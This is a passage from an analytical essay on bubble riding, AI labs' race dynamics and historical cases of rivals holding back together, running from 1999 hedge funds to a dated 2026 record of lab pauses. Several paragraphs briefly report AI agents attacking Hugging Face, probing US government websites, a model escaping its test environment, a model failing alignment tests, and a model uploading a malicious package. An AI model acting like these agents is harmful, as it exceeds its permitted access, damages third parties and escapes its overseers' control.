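| $25 million | 333,000 | +$8 million |
| $50 million | 167,000 | −$8 million |
| everything | none | −$25 million |

She is right about the share's value in every case. But if clients withdraw more than half of the remaining money, she loses overall, because she has to buy back too many shares at the peak price.

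A manager who avoids the overpriced share doesn't take this loss, but clients may still leave if competitors earn more. This penalty for sitting out makes traders in the bubble model wait longer. Contracts that restrict withdrawals help, but clients dislike being stuck with a bad manager, as Shleifer and Vishny point out. They expect a long record of success to protect older funds from withdrawals.

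Julian Robertson ran Tiger Management, one of the best-known hedge fund firms. He refused to buy into the internet boom, and Tiger sold almost all its technology shares in 1999. In October it doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six months, but clients still withdrew about a quarter of the assets of its Jaguar Fund in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund.

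George Soros's firm made the opposite choice. At the end of 1998 it held about the same share of its portfolio in technology as Tiger did, but in the third quarter of 1999 it raised that share from less than 20 percent to about 60 percent. Its Quantum Fund profited from the final rise and attracted new money, then suffered losses and withdrawals when prices fell. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the fund, had known that technology shares were overvalued. Abreu and Brunnermeier report that when asked why he hadn't sold earlier, he compared the market to a nine-inning baseball game: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000.

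Druckenmiller's answer is unusually direct evidence of bubble riding, because he says he knew the boom would end but misjudged when. The contrast with Tiger suggests why a manager might take that risk. Soros's firm survived its mistake, while Robertson lost his fund despite being right about the shares. But these are only two cases, and Brunnermeier and Nagel lacked the data to trace withdrawals at the other large firms. One of those firms, Omega Advisors, also held relatively few technology shares, so what happened to Tiger may not have been typical.

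Chuck Prince, then the head of Citigroup, made a similar remark in 2007 about having to dance as long as the music was playing. Brunnermeier lists it next to Druckenmiller's in his lecture slides. However, Prince gave a reason for staying in but no plan for getting out. A banker could say the same thing if he expected a crash and hoped to leave in time, feared losing business to competitors, or thought the good times might last.

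### Hoare's Bank in the South Sea Bubble

Pressure from clients cannot explain every case. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) examines the daily trades in South Sea Company shares by Hoare's Bank, a London goldsmith bank. The company had taken over much of the British government's debt, and its share price soared and collapsed in 1720.

The bank made more than £28,000, when £200 a year was a comfortable income for a middle-class family. Temin and Voth argue that this was not luck, because the bank held the shares for a long time despite giving many signs that it thought they were overvalued. Restrictions on short selling did not stop it from betting against the shares, and it did not have the conflicts of interest that arise when managers invest for clients. Temin and Voth conclude that the bubble grew so large because investors needed to act together to end it, as in Abreu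 and Brunnermeier's model.

The ledgers can show that the bank bought shares it considered too expensive and profited from them. They are weaker evidence that a group of informed investors could have burst the bubble, because a small bank that expected others to keep buying would have done the same either way.

Hoare's may also be unusual because it survived. Grossman (2013), reviewing Temin and Voth's later book *Prometheus Shackled*, notes that the bank's archive is so complete because it has stayed at the same address since before 1700. Banks that the bubble ruined are less likely to have left such records. Grossman also criticizes the book for generalizing from Hoare's after acknowledging how difficult that is.

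Isaac Newton sold his South Sea shares in 1720 at a profit of £3,500, then bought again and lost £20,000. Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion, in *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, examined every transaction in the shares of three major British companies during the bubble. Investors who had borrowed tended to buy after prices rose and sell after they fell, and they lost heavily. Thomas Guy sold his South Sea shares at an average of £420, about half of the later peak, according to Financial History (2018). He had paid less than a quarter of that price, so he kept a large profit even after losing some money on options he had sold. Unlike Robertson, he had no clients who could leave while the price kept rising.

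### Housing insiders who bought houses

The clearest evidence against the timing explanation comes from the American housing boom of the 2000s. Wall Street firms bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and many people later assumed that the bankers involved had seen the crash coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what these bankers did with their own homes.

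They selected 400 mid-level managers in the business, mostly from the registration list for its largest conference in early 2006. They compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside home building and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold homes. A banker might be rewarded at work for selling bad securities, but he would lose money if his own house fell in value, so his home purchases should be better evidence of what he believed.

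House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. If the managers had expected the fall, some might have sold their homes between 2004 and 2006. Since moving is expensive and the date of a crash is hard to predict, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones, which would be a weaker sign of awareness.

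They found neither. The managers put more money into housing during the boom, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive homes, and their property investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. The difference in behavior was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Many of the managers later sold homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had also expected their high incomes to last. Managers at firms whose share prices did badly in the crisis did particularly badly themselves.

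The study has some gaps. The managers could have protected themselves with other investments that property records don't show, although betting against house prices was difficult. They also didn't take out the risky loans they packaged, so they might have expected trouble among poorer borrowers without fearing for their own neighborhoods. And the sample leaves out top executives such as Prince. Still, the purchases are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that a national crash was close.

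Bad incentives may still have contributed to the crisis. Cheng and colleagues note that incentives can distort beliefs, so someone who earns more by being optimistic may become sincerely optimistic. This would make insincerity and honest error hard to tell apart in any boom, including the one in AI.

### What investors in AI are doing

In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54 percent said that AI shares were in a bubble, yet all the managers surveyed held an average of only 3.8 percent of their portfolios in cash. This looks like bubble riding, but the published averages don't show whether the managers who saw a bubble were the ones who owned the shares.

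Hedge funds were still buying technology shares in 2026. Particle.news' *Hedge Funds Push Tech Stakes to Records With Big Bets on Chips* describes a week in which they bought at the fastest pace in nearly three months, mainly shares in chipmakers and software companies. Some of these purchases closed earlier bets that prices would fall, so not all of them reflected new enthusiasm.

Managers whose clients compare them with the market may face more pressure to buy AI shares than Robertson faced to buy internet shares, because AI shares make up a larger part of the market. If the roughly 40 percent of the market that depends on the AI boom rises 30 percent in a year and the rest rises 5 percent, the market gains 15 percent and a fund without AI shares trails it by 10 percentage points. With the same price rises, the fund would trail by only about 5 points if AI shares made up 21 percent of the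 market, as technology shares did in March 2000.

Some AI investors have inside experience of the technology. Pension Pulse's *Top Funds' Activity in Q1 2026* (2026) added the hedge fund Situational Awareness to its list of leading funds. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner launched the fund in 2024, and its quarterly filings are closer than most to a record of how an AI insider invests. But such filings can appear 45 days after the quarter ends, and they omit short positions, so a fund that owns $1 billion of AI shares and has shorted $1.2 billion of them would appear optimistic about AI.

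Even a complete list of an investor's holdings would not show why she holds them. She may own AI shares because she thinks they are worth the price, because she plans to sell them before a crash, or because her clients would leave if she didn't own them. She could have any of these reasons without thinking that AI is safe. The hedge fund study could distinguish between them only afterward, by comparing each sale with the share's peak. Sales by AI company employees would be ambiguous too, since an employee with most of her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some shares even if she expects the price to rise.

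### Spending that cannot be sold before a crash

Technology companies can't get rid of a half-used data center just before demand collapses, the way their shareholders can sell stock. Their executives argue that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in spending too little. Meta was planning to invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028.

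This can be sound reasoning even for an executive who thinks a bust is likely. Suppose a company could spend an extra $100 billion. If it spends the money and the boom disappoints, it loses $60 billion, because it can put some of the equipment to other uses. If it doesn't spend the money and AI succeeds, it misses out on $200 billion in profit. Spending is the better choice if the chance of success exceeds 60/(60 + 200), or about 23 percent. An executive could therefore put the chance of a bust at 70 percent and still want to build.

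The calculation depends on what rivals do. If every company builds for the same customers, each is less likely to earn the $200 billion, and the industry may lose money. A company has a further reason to spend if it expects rivals to take its existing customers when it falls behind. This motive resembles the race models more than the bubble models, because the executive gains from having the capacity, not from selling it in time. The calculation includes only money the company could lose, so it leaves out any harm the technology might do to others.

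### Do interest rates show fear of catastrophe?

The risk of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one share to another, but it could raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) because people would save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of great success with AI would have the same effect, since people who expect to become rich have less need to save. Because long-term real rates were low when they wrote in 2023, they concluded that markets expected neither outcome within the next few decades.

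A standard formula in economics gives an idea of the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + (γ × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they grow richer. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent a year, the formula gives:

| What people expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no risk of extinction | 3% |
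| 10% growth and no risk of extinction | 11% |
| 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 8% |

Changes this large would be hard to miss, so low rates are good evidence that most investors did not expect explosive growth or near-certain doom. They are much weaker evidence about moderate fears. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is a yearly risk of 0.35 percent, which would raise the 30-year rate by about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation could easily hide an increase that small. If the same risk fell within the next ten years, it would add about one point to the ten-year rate, which would be easier to detect but still open to other explanations. Investors could therefore have fully accepted the 10 percent estimates that some heads of AI companies have given without a clear effect on rates.

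Investors who share those fears also have little reason to bet on them. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 10 percent of its price if everyone accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction before then. An investor who bet against the bond would earn at most that 10 percent, might wait years for it, and could lose clients in the meantime. The hedge funds of 1999 bought more technology shares even though they knew the shares were overpriced. Their behavior conflicts with the argument from interest rates, which assumes that informed people trade until prices reflect what they know.

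A rise in interest rates would not show that investors fear a catastrophe either, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centers also push rates up. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down.

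## The public record: what AI companies said and did

Few rules require AI companies to report how fast they are building, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own announcements. Still, outsiders know when the companies made promises, paused work and released models. Comparing these actions with the companies' warnings gives some idea of how far to believe the warnings.

### Earlier promises to stop

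In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading lab paused. Elon Musk signed, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Most signers did not work at a leading lab, so they gave up nothing by signing.

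OpenAI had made a more demanding promise in its 2018 charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If every lab kept such a promise, the race would end as soon as they agreed on a leader. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and a lab that thinks it is the safest is unlikely to decide that a rival does. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, neither repeated nor withdrew the promise. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

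In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise but added an exception. If a rival had already passed the same danger threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the total risk. A company that reasons this way about a shared disaster counts only the danger that its own restraint would remove. In version 3, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause alone and kept a narrower promise to delay if it had a significant lead and needed the time for safety.

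### Warnings and pauses in the summer of 2026

In June, Anthropic warned about AI models that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatures. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

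The signatories gave up little by signing, and they did not commit their employers to anything. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that fits the theory closely. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

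The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It learned of the attack a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported. The race models assume that a company knows how dangerous its own systems are, but OpenAI was slow to notice even what its agents had done. It paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune.

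OpenAI's own rules also called for a pause. In its Preparedness Framework, it had committed to stop development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. It had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack, might have reached that level in hacking. This is the clearest case of a lab doing what it had promised in writing, although the attack alone might have been enough reason to pause. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

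Some work stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI later said that on August 28 it had restarted a large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a few weeks later than planned.

Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his warning that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days after that, it revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described these announcements together. Pachocki's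 warning did not strictly contradict his company's progress, because "much longer" allowed OpenAI to continue for a while.

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on September 8, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but stayed at the company. Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both men seem to have believed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether leaving would reduce the danger.

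### September 12 and the governments' replies

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it bought "even an extra year or two", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

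Within 24 hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview. Sam Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. AI share prices fell in the following days, so at least some investors thought a slowdown was possible.

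Altman soon explained what he had agreed to. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala quotes him as writing that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He accepted that progress would be slower than it could be, and said that companies need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption. He added that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run it expected to make a model much more capable.

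The US government did not want a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that "we can't pause" because China would not. Later that month, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Trump argued that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China.

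Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the companies' calls as "fearmongering", and Beijing said they came from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Chinese officials therefore had reason to doubt the offer whether or not Amodei was sincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader shows good faith by letting its rival catch up, but Amodei proposed that the United States slow down only in ways that kept it ahead. Trump's remark gave China another reason to expect American labs to keep racing. Beijing's reply, in turn, made it easier for American officials to argue that China would not slow down either.

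### What the companies did next

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and hours later it stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. In later accounts, the company gave another reason for the pause, that a model had broken out of its test environment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they did not give a figure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

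On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Both companies supported pacing but continued to sell stronger models.

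Anthropic also went public, selling $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic spends much of its money on computing, so the sale gave it the means to build faster. Around the same time, the nonprofit METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI's own help.

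### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, after the share sale, Amodei (2026) announced a unilateral slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

Anthropic said it delayed training because it wanted stronger protection against theft of the model and better alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

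Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety work. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) described this rule as an experiment in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, researchers would be without the latest one about 15 percent of the time.

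Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right if the lead is three months, since the delay would use up about half of it. But six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the risk, and the delay slows only one company. METR's finding also makes the delay look smaller. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at double speed would equal 92 weeks of progress at the old speed.

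Anthropic's delay will not stop progress completely. It applies only to pretraining, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out, and the company continues to sell its current models. It can also use its computers for other work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of training. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. The evaluators now working there could also check, which makes the announcement easier to believe than a similar one would have been a year earlier.

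No rival announced a matching delay in the following days. Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any would. OpenAI replied the same day with its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future, but also that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. They did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

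OpenAI had paused for safety twice since the summer, so it may have felt it had already done its part. The same LessWrong discussion includes an estimate that the problems behind those pauses slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, each company lost several weeks within half a year, but at different times and without any agreement.

### Four readings of the record

People who follow the industry give four main explanations for why AI companies warn about the technology while continuing to advance it. Company heads may sincerely want to slow down but be unable to do it alone. They may be saying what the public wants to hear because warnings don't oblige them to act. They may want regulation that would hold back their competitors. Or they may believe that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead.

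An act helps distinguish these explanations only if a lab would be much more likely to do it under one than under another. Suppose a rival thinks a lab is equally likely to fear disaster or to be pretending. If a lab that fears disaster has a 60 percent chance of announcing a delay that would hurt its business, and a pretender has a 20 percent chance, an announcement raises the rival's estimate that the fear is real from 50 to 75 percent. If the delay would do so little harm that a pretender had a 50 percent chance of announcing it, the estimate would rise only to about 55 percent.

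| Act | Known cost | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Astra a few weeks late | its agents had attacked another company |
| OpenAI's September pause | not disclosed | its agents had misbehaved on government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | one planned release | customers may avoid a model that deceives them |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | unwelcome findings may become public | reassures customers and lawmakers |
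| Anthropic's delay | at least six weeks, and over 100 staff moved | good publicity, and support for the laws it wants |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that it fears catastrophe, because a company whose software had broken into someone else's systems would have reason to stop and fix it anyway. They do show that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks when its own tests or products go wrong, which is more than it would do if its safety rules were only for show.

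Anthropic's delay is more informative, because no incident forced it and the company moved staff as well as changing a date. Its shares rose 15.9 percent the day it announced the delay, so the delay may have cost its owners nothing. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news could have moved the price. In September, AI shares had fallen after the prospect arose of all the labs slowing down. Investors may fear a general slowdown but tolerate, or even reward, a short delay by one company that looks careful.

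These acts count against the view that the companies give up nothing when they warn of danger. They also qualify the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, but only by weeks, and the dangers they describe might take years of work to reduce. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the assurance they want about their rivals fits a stag hunt equally well, and small steps make sense in a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader loses only about 1.5 percent of its value if it slows down and its rival doesn't follow. Anthropic's delay could have been a small step of this kind, but it could also have been short because the company did not want to lose its lead.

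The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies seek regulation only for their own advantage. Amodei announced the delay and outlined new laws in the same essay, shortly before a new Congress takes office. His proposals include having the government block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would bind the most advanced company first, which makes it an odd request from a leader that only wants an advantage. But the leader may also be the company best prepared to comply, and a company that has just chosen to delay a model gives up less if the law then makes everyone wait.

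Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company that wanted one convenient set of rules would be more likely to ask for a federal law that states could not exceed. Altman said that labs should act without waiting for legislation, which is hard to explain if the only goal is legislation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suggested a better test when he wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Records of which bills the companies support and oppose in private could settle the question in a way that speeches and essays cannot.

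The belief that one's own company is safer than its rivals has the most direct support, because Amodei states a version of it. He writes that Anthropic's founders thought they could make AI less risky than it would be without the company. By his account, a careful company leads others to improve, because recruits and customers reward good practices and rivals copy them. This works better for a company in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

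These views explain why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but would not stop alone, and why the delay is shorter than the gap Amodei describes between leading companies. The incidents of 2026 give outsiders less reason to share his confidence. Anthropic found breaches similar to OpenAI's in its own tests, and one of its models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Coxon, who knew the company from the inside, did not think it was much better than OpenAI.

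A company can sincerely fear the race and also believe that it is safer than its rivals, and the record supports both for Anthropic. The two motives would lead to different behavior only if slowing down meant letting a less careful rival take the lead. A company that mainly feared the race might accept that in exchange for a general slowdown, while one that trusted only itself would not. Nothing the companies have done so far required them to make that choice. Less is known about Google and xAI, whose leaders endorsed Amodei's essay but did not announce comparable delays.

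### Was September 12 a synchronizing event?

Amodei's essay served as a public signal for company heads to speak out together. After the endorsements, each of the four leading American labs knew that the others had publicly called for a slower pace, and each knew that the others knew this too.

The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Advance notice ruins such a signal for traders, because they would sell just before it, but a lab has no reason to slow down before its rivals do. The danger is that a lab expecting a slowdown speeds up first to secure its position.

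The labs acted at different times. OpenAI's first pause came before the essay, so the essay cannot have caused it. OpenAI paused again 13 days after the essay, but this followed incidents with its own agents. Anthropic announced its delay 79 days after the essay, and both companies released stronger models in the meantime. The event may have affected openness more than speed. Anthropic gave its evaluators access, and Amodei notes that the White House accord encouraged other companies to take similar steps.

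Part of the reason may be that the labs had no single agreed way to pace development. A trader who sees the signal has one obvious response, which is to sell. A lab that wants to pace could train a smaller model, train the same model later, or keep the model from doing research. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. At the end of November, OpenAI still had no figure for a first limit.

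The incentives were also different, since slowing down does not protect a lab from its rivals' systems the way selling protects a trader from a crash. In a stag hunt, common knowledge that everyone favors restraint would be enough only if each lab also believed the others would act on it. Endorsements that required no sacrifice could not create that belief.

Anthropic's delay is a second test because it gave rivals an action to copy and time to copy it. A rival could also have slowed down without announcing it, and outsiders would not know for some time. If its rivals start training larger models before January while Anthropic waits, Anthropic will have less reason to extend the delay.

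## Historical cases in which rivals held back together

No rival had matched Anthropic's delay by early December 2026, but competitors in other fields have sometimes held back together. In 1974, biologists put off experiments they were eager to do. From 1958 to 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. In December 1997, foreign banks that wanted their money out of South Korea agreed to leave it there.

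### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They copied this *recombinant DNA* inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. If some of the new DNA was harmful, it might spread among people and animals.

After scientists at a 1973 conference raised concerns about the possible hazards of recombinant DNA, the National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg to study them. In the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer,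 to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers wanted the pause to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could keep the molecules from spreading.

A laboratory that carried on could hope to publish important discoveries first. But the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique, and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, so rivals could hardly suspect them of asking for a pause in order to catch up. The signers also kept the pause narrow. Four of them had worked on putting toad or fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, and they asked scientists only to weigh plans for such experiments carefully. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile research.

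Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed". That is hard to verify because the letter provided for no inspections, and a breach would probably have come to light only when a laboratory published its results or a colleague talked. But a scientist would have had to reveal a forbidden experiment to get credit for it, which was the main reward for cheating.

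Berg and his colleagues also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to have an advisory committee draw up guidelines. The NIH paid for much of American biomedical research, so a laboratory that ignored the pause risked losing future grants, even though the letter contained no threats.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The following year, the NIH issued rules for the laboratories it funded. The scientists had asked one another for a short delay with a definite next step, which was easier to accept than an open-ended ban.

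### The nuclear test moratorium

Testing let countries make lighter and more powerful nuclear weapons, and each country's generals feared that a rival would keep improving its weapons if they stopped testing. But radioactive fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958.

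At the end of March 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. Both countries carried on with their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after six months.

Meanwhile, scientists from both sides had met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, planned for October 31, unless the Soviet Union tested again.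 All three powers hurried to carry out more tests in September and October, much as an AI company might speed up if it expected a pause.

The Soviet Union went on testing for a few days after the negotiations began. The US had detected these tests by November 7, and Eisenhower declared that it was no longer bound by its offer but would keep holding back for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If Eisenhower had answered the first breach by racing permanently, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model threaten to do, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

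The United States could detect the tests because it had already surrounded the Soviet Union with listening stations. A technical report that Lay sent to the National Security Council describes the system (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958). Microphones recorded pressure waves in the air, seismometers recorded shocks in the ground, antennas picked up radio pulses, and analysts examined radioactive debris from the atmosphere. Together these methods could identify 90 to 100 percent of tests of 10 kilotons or more in the air or near the ground, but only 30 percent of 3-kiloton tests.

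Underground tests were harder to identify because the stations could detect a large explosion but could not show whether it was nuclear. Inspectors would have had to visit about 300 sites a year to check every suspicious disturbance of one kiloton or more in the Soviet Union and China, or 35 if they ignored anything below five kilotons.

The two sides argued for years about these visits. American officials first wanted about 20 a year, and President Kennedy eventually considered accepting five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He saw inspection as spying, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. An AI company that has fallen behind could have a similar reason to keep outside evaluators away, even if it did not intend to cheat.

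In 1959, Time reported that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed extending the moratorium, mainly because it held up research on compact weapons. Eisenhower let the American promise not to test expire at the end of that year. He announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that its laboratories would continue their weapons research. Even so, none of the three powers tested for another 20 months.

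In July 1961, Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov handed him a note warning that this would let the Americans improve their weapons too, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to the politicians. The *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records the reasons Khrushchev gave Jawaharlal Nehru that September. He said that France had continued to test, that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the West, and that countries had gone on making bombs during the testing moratorium. He also blamed the West's policy toward Germany, where the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin.

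Khrushchev was defending an unpopular decision, so these may not have been his real reasons. But France had never joined the moratorium, and its tests at least gave him an excuse.

The Soviet Union began testing on September 1 and exploded more than 40 devices in two months. In an address published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviets had prepared in secret for many months. The listening stations could detect explosions but not preparations. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He had considered keeping American laboratories ready to respond, but concluded that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen.

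In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left underground tests legal because they still could not agree on inspections. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty protected the public from much fallout, but Burr and Montford argue that it also made underground tests routine, which helped the superpowers develop new weapons. AI companies could produce a similar result if they limited only the work that outsiders can easily see and kept racing on the rest.

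### The loans to South Korea

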